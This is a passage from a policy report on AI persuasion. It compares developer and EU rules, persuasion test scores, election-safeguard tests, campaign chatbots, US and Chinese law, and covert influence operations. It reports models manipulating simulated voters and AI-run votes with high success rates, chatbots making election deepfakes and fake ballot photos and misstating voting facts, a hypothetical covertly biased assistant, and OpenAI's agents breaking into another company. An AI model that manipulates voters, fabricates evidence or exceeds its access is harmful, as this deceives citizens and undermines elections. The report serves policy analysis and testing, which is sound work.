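A very weak effect can still move many votes if it reaches enough people. If the same two million people used an assistant whose owner had secretly told it to favour the proposal, and the one-point shift from the field experiment applied to them, the proposal would gain 20,000 votes. That is more than twice what the open advocate gained from 40,000 conversations on the eve of the vote. Only a company with a very popular chatbot, or a government able to give such a company orders, could try this. The estimate is also extremely uncertain, because the experiment's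 margin of error runs from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000.

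## Persuasion limits written by AI developers and the European Union

The survey experiments measure how far a model moves opinion. A limit must also specify how large a shift is too large, who measures it and what the developer must then do. OpenAI, Google, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and the European Union have each written a rule on AI persuasion or manipulation. They did not write these rules for a treaty, but American and Chinese negotiators would probably start from them. Comparing the rules also shows what wording lets an outsider decide whether someone has broken one.

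### OpenAI's persuasion category

The earliest text is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from "low" to "critical". A model scored "medium" on persuasion if its output was about as effective as an ordinary news article, "high" if it matched a nationally known politician, and "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. These grades were vague, but OpenAI undertook not to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards were added. In August 2024 OpenAI put GPT-4o just inside "medium". That grade would have been much harder to defend for the models that beat champion debaters in 2026.

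OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI's five criteria require a harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI did not explain which of them persuasion fails. Measurability seems an unlikely answer, since many experiments have now measured persuasion. Severity is the obvious answer, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone or destroy any property. Persuasion could pass or fail the last criterion, because opinions drift back within months, but a government that wins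 by a few thousand votes stays in office for years.

OpenAI argued that persuasion needed society-wide remedies, such as provenance labels. It would handle the risk through its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. The company had dropped its limit on how persuasive its models could be but still restricted their political use. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The change is defensible because a company can monitor its customers more easily than it can make a model unpersuasive. But OpenAI can monitor only customers who use its own servers, so it cannot monitor the use of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

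European rules brought the subject back in May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI describes as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI set out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It set none for manipulation, so no test result would oblige it to hold a model back on this ground. The company called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

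OpenAI is now revising its main framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published after its own agents broke into another company, describes planned changes on monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Several developers added sections on the subject that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels and how often they require tests.

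Google's current persuasion threshold appears in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional harm "at severe scale" could reasonably follow. The threshold does not quantify the change, list the contexts or define a measure of severity. Google labels it exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

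Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment for measuring AI manipulation. Researchers record volunteers' attitudes and randomly assign them to one of three conditions, one without AI and two in which a model steers them, explicitly or not. They then measure attitudes again and give the volunteers an opportunity to act on them. This last step measures effects on behavior, which a test of opinion alone can miss, as the petition experiments showed. The researchers also distinguish efficacy, which is whether the model succeeds, from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics.

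Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. When a model reaches this threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. If the model has reached the critical level, Google has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Google also recommends moderate protection against theft of the model's parameters, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has other defences.

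In judging the remaining risk, Google may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is sensible for a company, because its restraint would achieve little if customers could go elsewhere. But in an agreement between the United States and China, the same provision would let each government excuse its own model by declaring it no worse than one from the other country. The rest of the wording has a similar weakness. The company that builds the model also decides what counts as "substantial", and a government with the same discretion could claim compliance for almost anything.

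### The Shanghai framework and its scores

The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark intolerable risk. A developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model that crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or release of one that crosses a red line. In the first round of tests, in July 2025, the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and none in the red. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports that newer models tended to have worse safety scores for persuasion.

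The February 2026 edition defines the risk as a significant shift in human or model opinions through dialogue, especially through "non-transparent or unfair cognitive influence". Because of the word "especially", the definition also covers fair and open influence. The scoring does not distinguish between fair and unfair influence either. In the first of two tests, a model tried to reverse the attitude of a voter simulated by an AI model, and the laboratory counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. In the second, the model tried to manipulate how other AI models voted.

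| Model | Developer | Shifted the simulated voter's attitude | Manipulated the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI (China) | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok-4 | xAI (US) | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance (China) | 90.7% | 91.7% |
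| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot (China) | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance (China) | 82.2% | 94.4% |

The two countries' models did about equally well. On average, the American models succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts in the first test and 79 per cent in the second, compared with 92 and 83 per cent for the Chinese models. But the ranking of individual models depended heavily on the test. Doubao came last at changing attitudes and first at manipulating votes. If the two governments had agreed on a ceiling of 90 per cent, Claude would have exceeded it only in the first test and Doubao only in the second, so each government would have had a good reason to prefer a different test.

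The researchers attribute the high success rates partly to a tendency in AI models to comply. Their proposed remedy is to train the model being persuaded to resist. They trained two Qwen models this way, using 9,566 records of human behaviour, and cut the average shift in the models' opinions by 62 and 49 per cent. This might protect AI agents from persuasion, but it does not protect human voters.

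The Shanghai tests may be most useful for an agreement because they show that a Chinese state-backed laboratory measured four American models and six Chinese ones with the same procedure, without any treaty or inspection. The framework binds no company, though Concordia AI has begun to work with at least one. Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, listed in the table as Zhipu AI.

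### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the only one of the four texts with legal force. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

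The ban in this article depends on what a system does to people, so nobody has to test a model's persuasion capability to apply it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot poses as a neighbour and tells a voter that the polling station has closed. This clearly deceives the voter and affects their decision. A court would have to decide whether losing one's vote is a "significant harm", since the Act's preamble mainly mentions damage to health and finances. A chatbot that openly represents a candidate and argues with accurate facts would fall outside the ban, even if it changed many voters' minds.

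The Act deals with elections more directly in its list of high-risk systems, which includes any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never encounter, such as scheduling software. An official can apply this rule by asking what a product is for, without measuring anything. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, which is milder than a ban. These duties will apply only from December 2027, because the EU has postponed them. The category also does not cover a general-purpose assistant whose maker never intended it to influence votes, although such an assistant reaches far more people than a candidate's chatbot.

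### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The usual account distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement to get a result. Lying, hiding one's purpose, inventing a deadline and playing on someone's loneliness all count as manipulation. The European Commission makes roughly this distinction in its guidelines on Article 5, and treats openness about a system's aims and respect for a person's free choice as signs of lawful persuasion.

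A test of opinion shift cannot distinguish persuasion by accurate information from persuasion by deception. Two chatbots might argue against leasing a port to a foreign company, one by accurately explaining the terms of the lease and the other by making up a rumour about spying. If each moves its listeners by ten points, they get the same score, though hardly anyone would want to ban the first.

A developer also cannot easily lower a model's persuasion score without making the product worse. To explain a mortgage well, a model has to pick out the relevant facts, guess what the customer has misunderstood and anticipate objections. A model needs the same skills to argue about immigration, and in the British experiments, conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Training a model to change opinions less would probably also make it worse at teaching.

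Drafters could isolate the effect of manipulation by running the test twice, once requiring the model to state its aim and use only accurate claims, and once without those restrictions. The agreement would limit the difference between the two results. However, instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Current evidence therefore suggests that the difference might be close to zero, in which case almost any model would pass.

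A treaty could instead limit tactics rather than effects, using something like Google DeepMind's measure of propensity. Graders would read conversations and count false statements, hidden aims and threats. This method would need no volunteers, and both countries could grade the same transcripts. Agreeing on the labels would be difficult. A Chinese grader might regard a reference to China's humiliation by foreign powers as history, while an American grader might see an appeal to resentment. Obvious deception, such as a chatbot denying that it is a machine, would cause fewer arguments, so a short list of such tactics would probably be easier to agree on than a general ban on manipulation.

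### Test audiences and languages

The candidate experiments showed how much a model's persuasion score depends on the audience, and it probably depends on the language too. A model trained mainly on English text may argue fluently about a Californian ballot proposal but write stiff, foreign-sounding Chinese about property tax in Chengdu. Its developer could truthfully report a low score by testing it in its weaker language.

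An agreement would therefore have to specify who takes part in the experiments, in which languages and on which issues. Each government would also have to allow experiments on its own citizens' political opinions and let the other see the results. China requires official approval for social surveys on behalf of foreign organisations, and American politicians would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese-designed study of swing voters. Using simulated voters, as in Shanghai, would avoid this problem but would not measure the effect on real people. A compromise might be to test persuasion on less sensitive subjects, such as recycling rules. This would assume that a model that persuades people about recycling also persuades them about tariffs, which nobody has shown to hold well enough to support a limit.

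### Company rules on campaign use

Rules about use avoid most of these measurement problems. OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying, for example, applies regardless of how many people a campaign persuades. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban after concluding that it also hindered policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing. The new version prohibited deceptive uses, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. A ban on all campaign work is easier to state, but it also stops a volunteer from getting help with a leaflet. A narrower ban can allow that help, but someone then has to decide which uses are deceptive.

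Either kind of rule is hard to enforce because a company can see a request but not its purpose. A campaign consultant and a schoolteacher could both ask for ten friendly replies to a parent worried about school funding. Investigators usually need a pattern across many requests or an outside tip to detect misuse, and the content may have spread by then. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories, some of which real outlets had already published. The rules are also terms of service, so a company can change them at any time.

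### Tests of election safeguards in autumn 2026

Before the American midterm elections in November, researchers and journalists tested the safeguards with ordinary requests. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots from February to August and again in October. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on detecting fakes after they appear, and a reason to have AI tools attach provenance labels to the material they create.

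Safeguards on images were much weaker than those on text, so a chatbot could refuse to endorse a false story in writing and still produce fake evidence for it. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic's description of tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group. The chatbots also made fraudulent government documents and deepfake videos of officials.

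McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. The story drew on a study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, for a non-profit organisation. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The rates ranged from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

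NPR's own test came closer to persuasion than the wrong deadlines, which were errors. When reporters pushed five chatbots for advice, four listed candidates to vote for. This would probably not break any of the rules described here, because no campaign was involved, the user had asked, and nobody had hidden anything. Yet if a popular chatbot consistently favoured one party in such lists, it could influence more votes than many campaigns do. A ban on political use would need another rule on how chatbots answer such requests, perhaps requiring them to decline or treat the candidates alike.

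All these testers worked from the outside, so the cross-checking of public chatbots suggested earlier for detecting covert persuasion could also test compliance with a rule on candidate lists or fake ballot photographs. But a government that wanted to influence the other country's voters could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where outside testers couldn't question it.

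## AI in election campaigns and the law in each country

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates and outside groups used AI chatbots to text with voters. A vendor gives a language model campaign-approved material and instructions on how to talk to people. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over when the voter replies. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

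### Replies and votes in the 2026 midterms

It is hard to know how many campaigns did this, because the vendors' clients prefer not to discuss it. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) gives figures from two companies. Convos had worked for ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026, halfway to its target for the year. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts.

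The fullest account is of the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos had trained the chatbot on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and practical details of the election.

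Taylor won easily, and the chatbot probably contributed little to the result. If all 10,000 people who replied had a full conversation and one in ten changed their vote, as respondents reported in the Canadian and Polish experiments, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes. If only 10 to 20 per cent talked at length, as at Vector, the gain would have been between 100 and 200 votes.

An ordinary text message might do as much. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes an experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms, in which text messages without AI raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The same increase among 1.1 million people would have added 2,750 voters, some of whom would have voted for Taylor's opponent.

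The earlier example of a ballot proposal assumed that 2 to 20 per cent of the people invited would hold a full conversation. In Wisconsin, fewer than 1 per cent replied at all. At that rate, a treaty that halved the persuasiveness of campaign chatbots would have changed a few hundred votes at most. Fundraising may be a better use for the chatbots, because campaigns already have lists of sympathetic people. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

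### What the campaigns told voters

The Wisconsin message disclosed that a machine was writing by introducing "a virtual assistant". It offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters", which hints at the purpose without stating it. Campaigns in North Dakota and California have to make such a disclosure in their first message, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule in July, as Javaid reported. A disclosure rule would probably leave most of a chatbot's persuasive effect intact, because the chatbot in the American candidate experiment persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

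Disclosure also does not help a voter whom the chatbot misinforms. Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that chatbots might give false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. A candidate could blame the software for a promise that won votes, and a voter would have little chance of proving the campaign had intended it.

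Many more voters probably saw AI-made advertisements than talked to a chatbot. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-made scene of his Republican rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and disclosed the use of AI in small print. Cornyn replied with an AI-generated video of Paxton that carried no disclosure, according to Deseret News. A Republican group then spent six figures on a campaign with a deepfake of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, singing in a dress. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) found that AI appeared almost exclusively in attacks on opponents. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated a Russia-linked fake video about Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

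Voters never see much of campaigns' remaining use of AI. In a March survey of political consultants, 64 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats said they used AI daily in their work, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Some Republicans also use Aaru, a company that polls simulated voters on candidates. A ban on "AI in campaigns" would cover all these uses unless its drafters exempted them, as the EU did for tools whose output voters never encounter.

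### American rules and the courts

As of May 2026, no US federal law specifically required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, but federal agencies had applied older rules to it. In January 2024, an automated call in a cloned voice of Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. The Federal Communications Commission then ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Later that year, the Federal Election Commission confirmed that the ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. Neither ruling would have stopped the Wisconsin chatbot, which sent text and did not pose as the other side.

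The states have gone further. By May, 29 of them had banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to disclose them, Deseret News reported. But the First Amendment to the Constitution protects political speech, and courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict it because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Speech does not lose this protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

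Federal judges have since ruled against deepfake laws in three states, including two California laws in August 2025. One would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge found that it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other banned distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video about elections. The court accepted that the technology raised a new question but saw no reason to depart from established free-speech principles (Lyons, 2025).

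Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or "changing the voting behavior of voters". Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law in January 2026. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes the case as a victory for satire. Hawaii's legislators had refused to exempt parody (The Washington Times, 2026). The wording about voting behaviour is a warning for treaty drafters, since every campaign advertisement tries to change how people vote.

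The Montana ruling matters most for an agreement on provenance labels, because the state's law required disclosure rather than banning anything. It required a disclaimer on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). In September, Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Her ruling stopped Montana from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political committee during the election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

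Trial judges made these decisions, and higher courts could disagree. The Supreme Court has long accepted some compulsory disclosure, including notices that tell viewers who paid for a political advertisement. A label requirement that applied equally to friendly and hostile advertisements might therefore stand a better chance in court than Montana's, but a rule that made comedians mark their jokes as fake would probably fare no better than Hawaii's.

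### Foreign money and foreign propaganda

US federal law bars foreign nationals, including governments and companies, from contributing to candidates or spending money to influence American elections. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas challenged the ban. One of them, a Canadian lawyer, wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. A federal court in Washington upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may reserve participation in its self-government for its own people, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012.

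The United States can stop a Canadian from paying for flyers, so it can presumably also stop a Chinese ministry from paying for a chatbot that asks Texans to vote for a particular senator. But the court in *Bluman* read the ban as covering support for or opposition to candidates, not discussion of issues, so the ministry's chatbot could argue against tariffs throughout the campaign if it didn't mention the candidates. The Federal Election Commission also concluded in 2021 that the federal ban does not cover ballot measures by themselves, though some states have their own bans. These gaps matter because chatbots seem to be most persuasive on issues where people have no settled view.

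American law relies on disclosure for the issues that *Bluman* left open. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and to label the material they distribute. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films on nuclear war and acid rain, and he challenged the law because the government classed them as "political propaganda". In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the classification, noting that Keene remained free to show the films. Courts would therefore probably uphold a requirement that a Chinese government chatbot name its sponsor.

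American citizens also have a right to hear what a foreign government tells them. A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*, a magazine from Beijing. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because having to ask for the magazine burdened the addressee's own rights. A law that blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because of its opinions on Taiwan would meet the same objection. Congress can still act for other reasons. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, relying on the risk to users' data rather than the app's possible influence on their opinions.

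### What Washington could sign

A president could not avoid these limits by putting a restriction into a treaty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court reviewed the cases of American women accused of killing their husbands on military bases in Britain and Japan. The military had tried them without a jury, under executive agreements with the host countries. The Court ruled the trials unconstitutional, and the leading opinion stated that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the Constitution's restraints. This principle applies whether or not the Senate has approved the agreement.

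The Court applied the principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). The District of Columbia had banned signs near a foreign embassy if they brought that embassy's government into disrepute. Officials defended the ban as part of the country's international legal duty to protect the dignity of embassies, but the justices struck it down. American diplomats have learned to plan for this problem. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it refused to accept any duty to restrict free speech under the covenant's article against war propaganda.

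The table sorts possible commitments by how an American court would probably treat them.

| Commitment | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies stop covertly using AI to persuade the Chinese public | Survives | The president directs the agencies, and no private speaker loses a right |
| Foreign governments may not pay for AI campaigning for or against American candidates | Survives | *Bluman* |
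| A foreign government's chatbot must name its sponsor | Survives | *Meese v. Keene* |
| Nobody may use AI to mislead voters about when or how to vote | Survives | The Supreme Court accepted such bans in passing in 2018 |
| A campaign chatbot must identify itself as a machine | Probably survives | It is a short, factual notice, like those on who paid |
| All AI-made political content must carry a visible label, satire included | Probably fails | The Hawaii and Montana rulings |
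| Internet companies must block a foreign chatbot because of its views | Probably fails | *Lamont* |
| Candidates may not use AI to persuade voters | Probably fails | It restricts political speech at its most protected |
| No political chatbot may exceed a set level of persuasiveness | Probably fails | *Sorrell v. IMS Health* |

*Sorrell* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors. Vermont defended the law partly by arguing that the pitches worked too well. The Supreme Court replied that the government cannot lawfully suppress speech because it fears the speech will persuade people. A cap on AI persuasion capability would have to overcome almost the same objection.

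Two arguments might save a cap. The government could present it as a product safety rule that applies to all models, whatever they argue for. It could also argue that a chatbot's output is not speech in the constitutional sense. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. But a campaign chatbot carries a candidate's message, and the voters who talk to it have their own right to receive that message. The second argument is therefore weakest for the political uses a treaty would try to limit.

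### Political use in a one-party state

Chinese citizens vote directly only for the people's congresses of townships and counties, and the Communist Party controls who can stand. Each congress elects the members of the one above it, up to the national level. Because there is no national popular vote for AI to influence, "political use" in China mainly means state propaganda, the censorship of unwelcome views, and what the party calls guidance of public opinion, in which officials steer what newspapers and platforms emphasise.

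In January 2019 Xi Jinping told the Chinese Communist Party's senior leaders to explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news, to have mainstream values govern the algorithms, and to improve the party's ability to guide opinion. In May 2024 a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration announced a language model that draws on a library of Xi's political thought. The administration also regulates other developers' chatbots, so an American negotiator who proposed limiting state use of AI persuasion would be asking China's regulator to restrict its own institute.

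Chinese law has special rules for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The term dates from 2018 rules and covers forums, chat groups, short-video apps and other services through which people can express opinions or organise. Since March 2022, a company that offers a recommendation algorithm with these capabilities has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own safety assessment. Rules from August 2023 extended this duty to public generative AI services and added a security assessment. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state.

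Companies prepare for this assessment by testing their models on a bank of questions. Official guidance from February 2024 calls for at least 2,000. These include at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse 95 per cent, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. China therefore already checks the political behaviour of models before release, which Washington does not do. But the test covers which opinions a model may express, not how effectively it spreads them. A survey experiment would also miss much of the effect, because a chatbot influences its users partly through what it leaves out. It might, for example, explain housing policy well but refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

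### China's rules on labels and human-like chatbots

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI-generated content to carry both a label that users can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-made and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users that AI made the content if they find one. If they find only other traces of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI. The measures prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

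The rules make it riskier for private citizens to create anonymous fakes, and they let the authorities trace political satire to its maker. An American who supports provenance labels as a defence against fraud might object to the rules for that reason. A label that named only the tool, like the one in the earlier example of a fake naval video, would not identify the user.

In December 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI that simulates a human personality and forms emotional bonds with users. The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours. It also prohibited services from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. This comes close to the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, though the draft grew out of concern about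 lonely people and children rather than elections. The draft also required training data to reflect core socialist values, so a chatbot could promote the party's opinions and still comply if it disclosed that it was AI.

Both the 2023 rules and the draft cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They would not cover a security agency that used a model only to write posts for Americans. China could therefore fully enforce its domestic rules without restricting any influence operation abroad.

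### Which country each rule would bind

A rule limited to election campaigns would fall almost entirely on the United States. It would cover every American candidate for Congress, while the Chinese government would give up little more than the use of chatbots in tightly managed local elections. American politicians who wanted such a rule could pass it without China, and would have to defend it in court either way. Taiwan would make an agreement even harder to reach, because it holds competitive elections and Beijing regards it as part of China. Negotiators would have to decide whether "Chinese elections" included Taiwan's. Beijing would be very unlikely to sign a text that treated Taiwan as another country, and Washington would be reluctant to sign one that treated Taiwan's elections as China's internal affair.

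A rule covering all persuasion by the state would reverse the imbalance. China's constitution describes the party's leadership as the defining feature of its political system, and the party regards guiding opinion as part of governing. The rule would cover its newspapers and school materials, and the recommendations of every large platform. It would also cover American officials such as Trump, who has posted AI-generated political videos, including one in October 2025 of himself in a fighter jet dropping sludge on protesters. But an American president could stop posting such videos and govern much as before.

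China already requires labels on AI-generated content by law, whereas an American law requiring visible labels on political content would probably fail in court. Beijing could therefore promise to require labels without changing its own law, then complain that Washington had not matched the promise.

The two countries also differ in how much foreign speech they let in. *Lamont* protects Americans who want to read Chinese state media or talk to a Chinese chatbot. China blocks most large American news sites, social networks and chatbots. If both governments gave up only covert persuasion, China could still address the American public openly, but the United States would have few ways to reach the Chinese public. American officials who value that access might therefore refuse such an agreement, or ask for something in return, such as an end to the censorship of the US embassy's posts on Chinese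 platforms.

### Bargains that remain

Machine-readable labels would be the easiest measure to agree on. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect in August 2026, requires large providers to put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio that identifies the provider and the system. China's hidden labels contain similar information. Experts from both countries could agree on a format that each side's software can read, and American companies outside California's reach could adopt it voluntarily. Viewers would not see the labels, so the agreement would avoid most of the problems with requiring labels on satire. The labels would not identify AI-made content if someone removed the mark or used an open-weight model that never adds one.

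Each government could also ban a short list of deceptive tactics under its domestic law. Chinese regulators and several American states already object to chatbots that hide that they are machines. These bans would treat a Texan candidate and a Chinese propaganda office alike, and both could still persuade people openly. Both systems could therefore accept them, but they would do little to reduce persuasion.

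A promise not to use AI to covertly influence the other country's public would do more, and it would require neither a new American law nor any change to the Communist Party's work inside China. It would need to cover issues as well as candidates. Otherwise, an agency could switch from influencing a Senate race to influencing opinion on tariffs and still claim to have kept the promise. Both governments would also have to stop covert activity that they rarely admit to.

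## Covert influence operations by both governments

Both governments have used fake accounts to influence people abroad, and most of the posts that researchers could measure reached very few readers. The public record of Chinese operations is much longer than that of American ones, partly because American platforms, AI companies and universities look for influence operations and publish what they find, while Chinese companies publish very little about American operations. The difference is therefore weak evidence about which government runs more of them.

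### Spamouflage

The best-known Chinese network is Spamouflage, which the New York research firm Graphika has monitored since 2019 and found on more than 40 platforms. Its operators use fake and hijacked accounts to spread pro-China videos and cartoons and to attack Beijing's critics. In 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Graphika found 15 X accounts and one TikTok account in a Chinese-linked network whose operators posed as Americans or US-focused activists (Axios, *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions*, 2024). Xi had reportedly assured Biden that China would not interfere in that election. One of the TikTok videos reached 1.5 million views before it was removed, Michigan Public (2024) reported, but this was unusual for the network. In February 2026,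 Graphika found that the network was using AI to produce posts in two languages about the elections of Tibet's government in exile.

The network was active again before the 2026 midterms. Four days before the vote, Graphika reported on its blog that accounts posing as American voters had questioned the integrity of the elections. Another account, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture while posting about American politics. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had hijacked the account or bought it. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, quoted Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". Linvill thinks the network is better at harassing Chinese dissidents abroad into silence, a harm that a test of opinion shift would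 not detect.

### Operations in OpenAI's threat reports

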